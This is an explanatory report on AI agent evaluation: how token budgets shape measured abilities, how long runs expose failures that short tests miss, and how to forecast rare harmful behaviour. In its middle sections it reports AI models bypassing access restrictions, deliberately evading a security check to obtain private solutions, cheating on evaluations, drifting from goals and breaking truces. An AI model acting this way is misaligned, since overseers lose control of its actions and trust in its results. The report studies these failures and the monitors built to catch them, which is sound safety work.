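A token limit therefore also roughly limits task length. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens and token use grows in proportion to task length, a budget of 2.5 million is enough for tasks of up to 75 minutes, and 50 million is enough for tasks of up to 25 hours.

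AISI's largest single tests fit this pattern. In one of them, The Last Ones, an agent attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, ending with stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. By May 2026, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI thought larger budgets would probably improve performance further. The network had no active defenders and the agent started with access to it, so these results don't show how the models would do against a defended company.

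### Time horizons that depend on the budget

AISI and METR summarise a model's abilities with a time horizon. An 80% time horizon of two hours means the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. Evaluators estimate the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths.

AISI had been estimating horizons with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. It later found that raising the budget to 50 million lifted the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

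The 14-hour figure is very uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. AISI said in May that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The later figure relies on a statistical fit to estimate where the models would begin to fail.

With 20 times the budget, the horizon rose about sevenfold, which is also less than the relationship between tokens and task length would suggest. If agents failed only for lack of tokens, it should have risen at least 20-fold. Either agents also fail for reasons that more tokens don't fix, or the lack of longer tasks is lowering the estimate, and probably both are true.

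The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. The 4.7-month estimate covers a somewhat different period, so this comparison is only illustrative.

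The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that this was mainly because these models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. Reductions in token use were less regular. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

AISI kept the 2.5 million token cap for its published trend so that it could compare new models with old ones and still see some failures. Capped tests are a sensible way to rank models but a poor way to find out what a well-funded attacker could do. Because newer models benefit more from large budgets, the cap will hide more of their ability each year.

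### Where more tokens stop helping

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run a program or try an exploit and learn from what happens, but it can't test medical advice on a patient.

Raising the token limit can help only runs that reached it, unless the tester also changes the rule that ends a run when the model keeps giving the same answer. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, that rule ended at least 92% of unsolved runs, so few reached the limit. On TerminalBench, more than a third of unsolved runs reached it.

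Splitting the same token budget across several runs can still raise the score. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted a score above the overall median as a success. It rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only three points on FrontierMath. These gains are useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten answers is right.

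Performance on some software tasks also levels off. When AISI published its results with Irregular, it noted that METR's work suggested that gains might not continue at high budgets for all software engineering. METR's original method for measuring time horizons relied on performance levelling off. METR (2026) recalls in a review of ways to measure ability that evaluators gave models enough tokens for their success rate to level off, then reported that rate. This works well if the success rate does level off, but if it keeps rising, there is no natural token budget at which to measure it.

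Even within cybersecurity, the effect of a larger budget depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, which tests attacking skills, rose with the amount spent. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with fewer tokens and less money than some other models.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, argues more broadly that these gains have limits. The analysis was a fellowship project with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doesn't necessarily share its conclusions. In every release period the analysis covers, extra tokens brought diminishing returns, and scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, which generally grew over time.

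AISI also found diminishing returns, since each extra token adds less on a logarithmic curve. The evidence for a plateau is weaker. Ruiloba Portilla grouped results by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best models in each group, so the set of models differs from point to point on the curve. A flat curve therefore doesn't show what would happen if one of those models had more tokens. The data also come mostly from question-and-answer tests, with few long agent runs.

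The two analyses also seem to differ on whether newer models gain more from each increase in tokens. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend. McFadyen and colleagues found a very strong one on AISI's cyber tasks, where the correlation between a model's release date and the steepness of its curve was 0.94, and a weaker one on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. But they found a correlation of only 0.07 on Humanity's Last Exam, which both analyses include, so the difference is probably mostly due to the choice of tests.

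### Deciding when a budget is large enough

Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at a hard task with each of several budgets. Tokens cost $1 per million and, to keep the sums simple, every attempt uses its whole budget:

| Budget per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
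|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | $500 | 2 | $250 |
| 10 million | $1,000 | 10 | $100 |
| 20 million | $2,000 | 25 | $80 |
| 40 million | $4,000 | 35 | $114 |
| 80 million | $8,000 | 40 | $200 |

The cost per successful attempt is lowest at a budget of 20 million tokens. With a small budget, almost every attempt fails and the money is wasted. With a very large one, most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the agent made a fatal mistake much earlier. AISI and Irregular found U-shaped cost curves like this on their difficult tasks, and AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget.

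The lowest point is a good estimate of what a success would cost an attacker who can keep trying, but it doesn't show the most the model can do. In this example, an evaluator who stopped at 20 million tokens would report a success rate of 25%, although 40% is possible. The higher rate matters if a failed attempt would alert the defender, leaving the attacker only one chance. Finding the lowest point also requires at least one success, and someone who tested The Last Ones with 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would have seen only failures.

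AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets". Evaluators would raise the budget until a model stops solving new tasks, to distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one that ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used a similar test, comparing scores at the full budget and at half the budget. They treated growth as weak if it was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points per doubling.

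That standard is strict for the number of runs, because one lucky success could change how a model was classified. Each model made 355 attempts at AISI's narrow cyber tasks (five at each of 71 tasks). One success in the second half of the budget raised the score by 0.28 percentage points, which counted as weak growth, while two raised it by 0.56 points, which counted as continued improvement.

Testers can make this comparison without separate runs by checking the record of a long run to see whether the agent had succeeded by the halfway point. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with half the budget. An agent that can check how many tokens remain, like those in *Agent in a Bottle*, may plan differently when it has fewer. METR notes that nobody yet knows how large this effect is.

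Evaluators would also have to repeat the check for each new generation of models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study levelled off earlier than the rest, so a budget large enough for them would have been too small for newer models. Shorter runs may help with part of this. Jorgensen and colleagues used 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens to tell successive generations apart, but they could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is a problem for any forecast from small tests.

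AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces another money-saving tool, optstop, which stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. Pilditch explains in *Knowing When to Stop* that evaluations often repeat every task the same number of times, even when some results are already clear. On public benchmarks, optstop skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

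This doesn't fix a token limit that is too low, but the savings could pay for longer runs. An evaluator who cut 57% of runs could make the remaining runs 2.3 times as long for the same money. An agent evaluation with only five runs per task has fewer runs to cut, and AISI says leaner designs will save less.

Evaluators could also set a budget by comparing it with the cost of hiring a human. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for a run of The Last Ones. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the same 20 hours of work, so even 100 million tokens is cheap by comparison. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for separating these two reasons for rising token use. If agents use more tokens only because they are doing larger tasks, their cost relative to a human's need not rise. METR's review describes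 a measure based on the same comparison, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest sum at which an agent still does at least as well as a human who spends the same amount.

Readers need to know what budget evaluators used. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources for these benchmarks, including developers' reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 did not report a token limit and 57 did not report a turn limit. AISI now tests models at several budgets and recommends publishing the full curve of score against budget, which would at least let readers see whether the score was still rising at the largest budget.

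### Tasks that are too short

A test that contains only short tasks can't show whether a model can do long ones, even with a larger budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, in which only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

Even if a model solves all five tasks, that is weak evidence that it can reliably solve long tasks. If the five were a random sample of long tasks, a model that solves only 55% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving all five. A tester would need 14 long tasks without a failure to be equally confident that the success rate is above 80%. Repeating the same five tasks would only show how reliably the model solves those five.

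METR had already enlarged the suite in January, when it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) warned that models were solving so much of the suite that the results depended increasingly on how analysts fitted the curve. Correcting one mistake in the fitting method lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on older models. Recent models fail so few tasks that there is less evidence of where their limits are, so their estimates depend more on the assumptions behind the curve.

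AISI's cyber suite is also running out of hard tasks. Claude Mythos Preview solved its six longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. This can happen even when testers stop a model from reasoning in writing before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's Astra this way and found that it solved nearly every task, so the estimate of its 50% time horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

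Longer tasks are expensive because they also need larger token budgets. In MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks. That is 20 times the budget in AISI's study with Irregular. AISI is now building harder simulated networks, some with active defences.

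Someone also has to check how the agent succeeded. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success after 40 million tokens may not be evidence of the skill the task was meant to test.

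## An OpenAI model built for long tasks: failures its evaluations had not captured

A larger budget gives an agent more time both to solve a hard task and to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use under monitoring, the model behaved in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

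In one incident, the model found a better training method while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, which call for posting results publicly on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way past a restriction on outside access, then posted the results there. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

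In the other incident, the model was trying to solve a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it deliberately evaded the check and wrote openly about doing so in its reasoning and its comments to the user.

A short evaluation could miss such behaviour because it gives the model fewer chances to misbehave, because the model forgets its instructions only on long runs, or because graders check actions one at a time and each seems acceptable. OpenAI mentions all three but doesn't say how much each contributed.

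### More steps, more chances

As in long conversations, the chance of a violation grows with the length of the task, even if the model's behaviour doesn't get worse along the way. If a model has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 2% over 20 steps and 63% over 1,000.

If this were the whole explanation, short tests could have found the problem. Fifty runs of 20 steps contain 1,000 steps in total, so they have the same 63% chance of including a violation. The testers' mistake would be to report the rate per run without accounting for the greater length of real runs. If 150 runs of 20 steps are all clean, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.1% per step, which still allows up to a 63% chance of a violation in a 1,000-step run. To bring that limit below 1%, testers would need about 300,000 clean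 steps, in either 15,000 short runs or 300 long ones.

The contest incident fits this pattern less well. If a model needs 300 steps to find a way past a restriction, a 20-step test won't show it succeeding. But the test could show the model starting to look for a way past, if the testers put the restriction near the beginning and counted the attempt as a failure.

The steps are probably not independent either, because some tasks are far more likely than others to elicit misbehaviour. The table compares a model that has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving at each step in every run with one that has a 2% chance per step in 5% of runs and none in the rest. At the first step, both have a 0.1% chance on average.

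| Steps | Same risk in every run | All the risk in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0% |

One of these two models is about 13 times as likely as the other to break a rule during a long run, but a 20-step test could hardly distinguish them.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same scenarios with limits of four and ten turns, and the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If every turn had carried the same independent risk, a share of 43.3% in four turns would have risen to about 76% in ten. Some of the gap may be because runs could end before the limit, but the scenarios probably also differed in how risky they were. In scenarios designed to test instability over long runs, the unsafe share rose more, from 62.9% to 80.0%.

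Researchers have had a similar debate about agents that fail at their tasks. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, so its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data can't settle this. Suppose an agent's risk of failure per step is 10% on the harder half of its tasks and 1% on the other half. At the first step, the average risk is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on the harder tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining runs is 2.2%, although the risk on each kind of task hasn't changed.

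Zhao proposes running every task more than once, because if the differences lie in the tasks, repeated runs of the same task will tend to have the same result. On METR's older data, this method gave evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with that data. On METR's newer data, the result depended on how the human times were obtained. Zhao studied failed tasks rather than misconduct, but testers could also repeat tasks to see whether rule-breaking is spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in a few.

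An error can also lead to further errors within a run, as in a long conversation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this "self-conditioning". The researchers read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, though they note that whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

The formula remains useful as a lower bound. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the chance of a violation is at least e at every opportunity, whatever came before, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − e)^n. The number n counts only the points where the agent could break the rule. A run of 1,000 steps may contain only ten such points, and testers who know where they are can build a much shorter test around them.

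### Forgetting earlier instructions

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. If a model reliably follows a rule for 100 steps and then forgets it, a million runs of 20 steps would not reveal the failure.

Shen and colleagues tested this with 103 scenarios in which an agent receives a safety rule, does other things for a while and then returns to the original task. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. Much later, the user asks it to carry on cleaning. The researchers varied the length of the history and whether the user repeated the rule. These are the shares of runs in which GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule:

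| History | Rule repeated | Rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Neither a long history nor the lack of a reminder did any harm by itself. A tester who lengthened the history but repeated the rule in each request would have missed the problem. The other four large models broke the rule in 8.9% to 9.7% of runs with a long history and no reminder. The long histories had 56 to 160 turns but only about 6,000 tokens, so this test fits within a typical token budget.

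Models may also stop following some kinds of instruction sooner than others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested instructions to include certain things in every reply and to avoid others. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of replies at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. A check for the incident number alone would have missed the decline. These were formatting rules, which models may follow less reliably than safety rules. One of the four models with detailed results, Gemma 4 31B, showed almost no decline.

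On very long runs, context compaction can also remove an instruction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, points out that a summary written to preserve what the task needs may omit a safety rule that hasn't come up yet. A test that fits inside the context window doesn't trigger compaction, so it misses this failure.

In the contest incident, the model may have forgotten the instruction to post only to Slack, or it may have remembered the instruction but given the contest's rules priority. Testers could repeat the run with a reminder just before the model posts its results. If it still posted publicly, they could rule out forgetting.

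### Acceptable steps in an unacceptable sequence

Many safeguards check one action at a time. OpenAI uses the attempt to obtain private solutions to show why this can fail, since each step can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. A simpler example is an agent allowed to read customer records, write summaries and publish web pages. If it summarises the records and publishes the summary, it exposes private data even though each step was permitted.

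Three steps would fit easily into a short evaluation, but the grader would need to consider them together to catch the problem. Even a test of 1,000 steps would miss it if the grader judged each step separately.

Graders can't rely on the agent to point out the danger. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a model acting as judge flagged 65 unsafe actions in agents' records. The agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of these actions, and 75% were irreversible. The total depended heavily on which model was the judge. The researchers also found that some ordinary mistakes, such as declaring a task finished too early, appeared only late in a run.

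### Goal drift and a simulated year in business

An agent may also move away from its original goal over a long run, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. The agents' overall goal was to reduce emissions, but they first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents favoured profit afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64.

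When the researchers replaced the profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. This suggests the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour, although the direct evidence for copying was weak. If they were copying it, a tester can't reproduce the drift by padding a prompt, because the history has to contain the agent's own actions.

Newer models do much better from a clean start. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in the same simulation, even under pressure to change goals. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. The clean 30-step result is therefore weak evidence of how these models would behave after a serious mistake at step 200. Testers can check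 this with little effort by starting from a history that has already gone wrong, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

Epoch AI describes a much longer test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, over many millions of tokens. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents typically broke down after misunderstanding their situation, such as by believing an order had arrived when it hadn't. These breakdowns were not directly related to the context window filling up, so a test that stopped when the window was full could have missed them.

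More capable models can stay coherent and still behave badly. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 made and broke 11 truces with competitors across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It also paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

An agent has to make a truce before it can break one, so a very short test could not have shown that behaviour. Ignoring a refund request takes only one step, so a short test might have caught it. The simulation doesn't separate the effect of length from that of a strong incentive to make money. Vending-Bench 2 also uses only five runs per model, and a behaviour that appears in none of them could still occur in up to 45% of runs.

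### New evaluations, training and monitoring

OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. It argues that evaluations should match real use in the length of runs as well as in the tasks, and reports that better results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, which helped the model follow them for longer.

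A new monitor reviews the whole run as it happens. If the model seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. This helps with sequences of steps that are each acceptable but together bypass a restriction, though it can require a lot of reading. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the monitor rereads everything after every step, it reads about 500 million tokens in a 1,000-step run. Checking every 50 steps reduces this to 10.5 million, but the model could then take up to 49 more steps after a problem arises before the next check.

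False alarms also accumulate over a long run. If the monitor wrongly pauses the model at 1% of checks, a run with 20 independent checks has an 18% chance of at least one unnecessary interruption. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing such interruptions.

Shen and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which one part reminds the agent of relevant rules and another checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. With this system, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs with long histories. The runs repeated 103 scenarios five times each, which is weaker evidence than 515 different scenarios would be. If the scenarios are the independent units, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of rule-breaking. The share of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed safely also rose from 76.3% to 94.0%, so the system wasn't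 just blocking everything.

That second measurement matters because training a model to respect limits can also make it give up too easily. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had gone beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle.

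OpenAI did not publish how long the runs were, how many it tested, or how often the model misbehaved before and after the changes. Readers therefore can't calculate a rate per step or check how closely the new evaluations match real use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey from May 2026, recommends measurements that would help, including rates per step and per run, tests at increasing lengths, and the number of steps before the first violation.

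### Replaying known failures

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. If OpenAI considered outcomes when it judged severity, the safeguards may have looked better than they were because these actions happened to fail.

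OpenAI notes that the model may also act differently in a replay than in the original run, because of randomness and because the recreated environment is imperfect. If the model misbehaves in half of all replays, a single replay without misbehaviour shows very little, and testers would need five in a row before the probability of seeing that by chance fell to 3%. To measure how well the monitor catches misbehaviour, testers should count only replays in which the model misbehaved. Even if the monitor caught all of 20 serious cases, it could still miss up to 14% of similar ones.

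Replay tests the failures that OpenAI already knew about, much like a regression test in ordinary software. The TimSort test had the same weakness, because it built its array from the worst case already described in a paper. Testers could learn more from replay by holding out some incidents, developing the safeguards on the rest, and replaying the held-out incidents only at the end, though all the incidents would still be ones that somebody had noticed.

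### Monitored use as a further test

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause that use. Use can easily involve more steps than an evaluation. If 100 employees each start one 1,000-step run a day, the model takes 100,000 steps daily. If each step had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a violation, one would occur about once a day, whereas an evaluation of 100 runs of 20 steps would have only about a 2% chance of including one. Employees also give the model tasks that testers wouldn't have thought of.

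Microsoft learned about Bing Chat's long sessions in a similar way, but from the public. Keeping a model inside the company reduces the number of people it can harm, though the contest incident shows that it can still affect people outside. Closing the post could not make other contestants forget the method. The monitor has to stop irreversible actions before they happen.

Monitored use also depends on the monitor detecting what goes wrong. OpenAI said in July that it had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, but it didn't give the number of runs. By late September, Boston 25 News was citing reports that OpenAI's models had hacked into websites without the company's knowledge during testing. Developers can estimate how much a monitor misses by having people read a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. If the readers reliably recognise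 violations and find none in 300 runs, the share of unflagged runs with a violation is probably below about 1%.

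## Forecasting rare behaviour: estimating from small tests what large ones would show

Monitored use reveals a rare failure only after it has happened. Developers would rather predict it from a small test, but finding no failures in that test is a poor basis for a prediction on its own. If a model gives no harmful reply to 1,000 queries, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 300 harmful replies in 100,000 queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes how to get more information from the same queries by measuring how likely each one was to produce a harmful reply.

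### The riskiest query in a larger set

A language model can reply differently to the same query, so a query it usually refuses may occasionally get dangerous instructions. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour being tested for. If 3 of 1,000 replies to a query contain dangerous instructions, its elicitation probability is about 0.3%. A tester who sees only one reply could rarely tell this query from one that produces such instructions once in a billion replies.

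The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as testers add queries, just as the tallest of 1,000 people is usually taller than the tallest of ten. The extra queries are no riskier on average, but they give testers more chances to draw an unusually risky one.

For a larger set of queries, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability, the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one bad reply if the model answers each query once. That last chance can be high even when every query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a bad reply, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

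### Fitting the formula

Probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because a rising straight line eventually passes 100%. The researchers therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

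log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

To forecast the highest score among n queries, they look for the score that one query in n exceeds. The share is then 1/n, which gives:

score = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints "log n − b" here, which doesn't follow from its previous line.) The researchers justify the Gumbel pattern mainly by analogy with how language models improve with training, so the case for the formula depends on how well it predicts.

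Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries, and these are the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities:

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score | Share of queries at or above it | Log of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100% | −1.933 | 0.1% | −6.91 |
| 2 | 0.060% | −2.004 | 0.2% | −6.21 |
| 3 | 0.040% | −2.057 | 0.3% | −5.81 |
| 4 | 0.030% | −2.093 | 0.4% | −5.52 |
| 5 | 0.020% | −2.142 | 0.5% | −5.30 |
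| 6 | 0.018% | −2.154 | 0.6% | −5.12 |
| 7 | 0.015% | −2.175 | 0.7% | −4.96 |
| 8 | 0.013% | −2.191 | 0.8% | −4.83 |
| 9 | 0.011% | −2.210 | 0.9% | −4.71 |
| 10 | 0.010% | −2.220 | 1.0% | −4.61 |

The forecast for 100,000 queries then takes three steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the last column against the scores by least squares. This gives a = −7.70 and b = −21.70.
2. Put n = 100,000 into the formula. Its logarithm is 11.51, so the score is −(11.51 − 21.70) / −7.70 = −1.323.
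3. Convert the score back to a probability, which gives 2.3%.

No query in the test had more than a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, but the tester should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce it about once in 43 attempts.

The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the top query had an elicitation probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast would rise from 2.3% to 5.1%. The forecast for a billion queries would rise from 32% to 53%.

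The formula's forecast always approaches 100% as n grows, so it can't describe a behaviour whose probability levels off at, say, 5%. The formula also can't be fitted if the behaviour never occurs in the test, because an elicitation probability of zero has no score.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Another model wrote 100,000 queries about each. For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would reply with one particular sentence containing harmful information. They could do this without generating any replies, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write.

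They then made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of the queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others, which is 10 to 900 times as many.

A second group of tests used multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed power-seeking, resistance to shutdown, or an attempt by the model to copy itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt and forecast how likely the model was to choose that answer under the worst prompt.

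They compared their method with a simpler one, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. Ordinary queries then influence the forecast as well as extreme ones. The table converts the average errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means that a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions: highest probability | 47 | 235 |
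| Dangerous instructions: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous instructions: chance of at least one | 19 | 330 |
| Bad multiple-choice answers: highest probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Bad multiple-choice answers: share of system prompts that produce one | 11 | 12,500 |

A factor of 47 is less bad than it sounds, because the probabilities of producing one exact sentence were tiny and the average error was less than two percentage points. Larger test sets reduced the factor, to between 16 and 29 with 1,000 test queries.

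The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability of dangerous instructions in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the older log-normal method. An underestimate gives developers false reassurance. But the two methods had similar errors when the researchers averaged the model's answers over sets of ten questions.

Most harmful replies don't match one exact sentence, so the researchers also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They generated 100 or 500 replies to each query and looked for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test set would not rise.

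This version requires generating 100 replies to each of 1,000 test queries. That is 100,000 replies, ten times as many as answering 10,000 new queries once each. The method needs fewer different queries, which helps when testers have only a small sample from real users, but it may not reduce computation. Jones and colleagues suggest generating fewer replies for queries unlikely to be among the ten riskiest by stopping early.

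They also argue that the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, about 1,000 times the largest increase in their tests of the highest probability. In the worked example, changing one query moved the forecast by about 3 percentage points at 100,000 queries and 21 at a billion.

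### Estimating what a fuzzer has yet to find

Fuzzing has a similar problem, because a week without a crash doesn't prove that the next week would be free of them. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a solution from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once or twice to estimate how many remain unseen. In fuzzing, a "species" can be a path through the program.

The chance that the next input takes a new path is roughly the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, divided by the total number of inputs tested so far. If an input picked at random from those tested had come last, it would have revealed a new path only if no other input took the same one. The share of inputs for which this is true is therefore a reasonable estimate of that chance.

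Böhme ran AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had turned up exactly once, so about one input in 142,000 should reveal a new path. After 24 hours the estimate was one in 1.3 million. If the testing tool counts every new kind of crash as a new path, the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash can't be higher than the chance that it reveals a new path.

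If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit for crashes about 30 times lower than Böhme's estimate. That estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue fuzzing, because it shows how often the fuzzer still reaches new behaviour.

A related formula estimates the total number of paths from how many have been seen exactly once and how many exactly twice. It gave about 6,370 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. The second estimate implied that the fuzzer, AFL, had found 98% of the paths and that only about 100 remained. But AFL found about 300 more by the end of the week, for a total of 5,392.

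One reason such forecasts go wrong is that a coverage-guided fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries, so its chance of finding a particular error rises during a run. An estimate that assumes a constant chance can therefore be too low. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) describes this effect and proposes estimators that allow for it. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) notes that this effect still prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach.

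Even a short-range forecast can be far off when progress is sudden. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the code. The forecast for the 15-minute mark was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Statisticians usually advise extrapolating to no more than twice the original sample, and this forecast was well within that limit.

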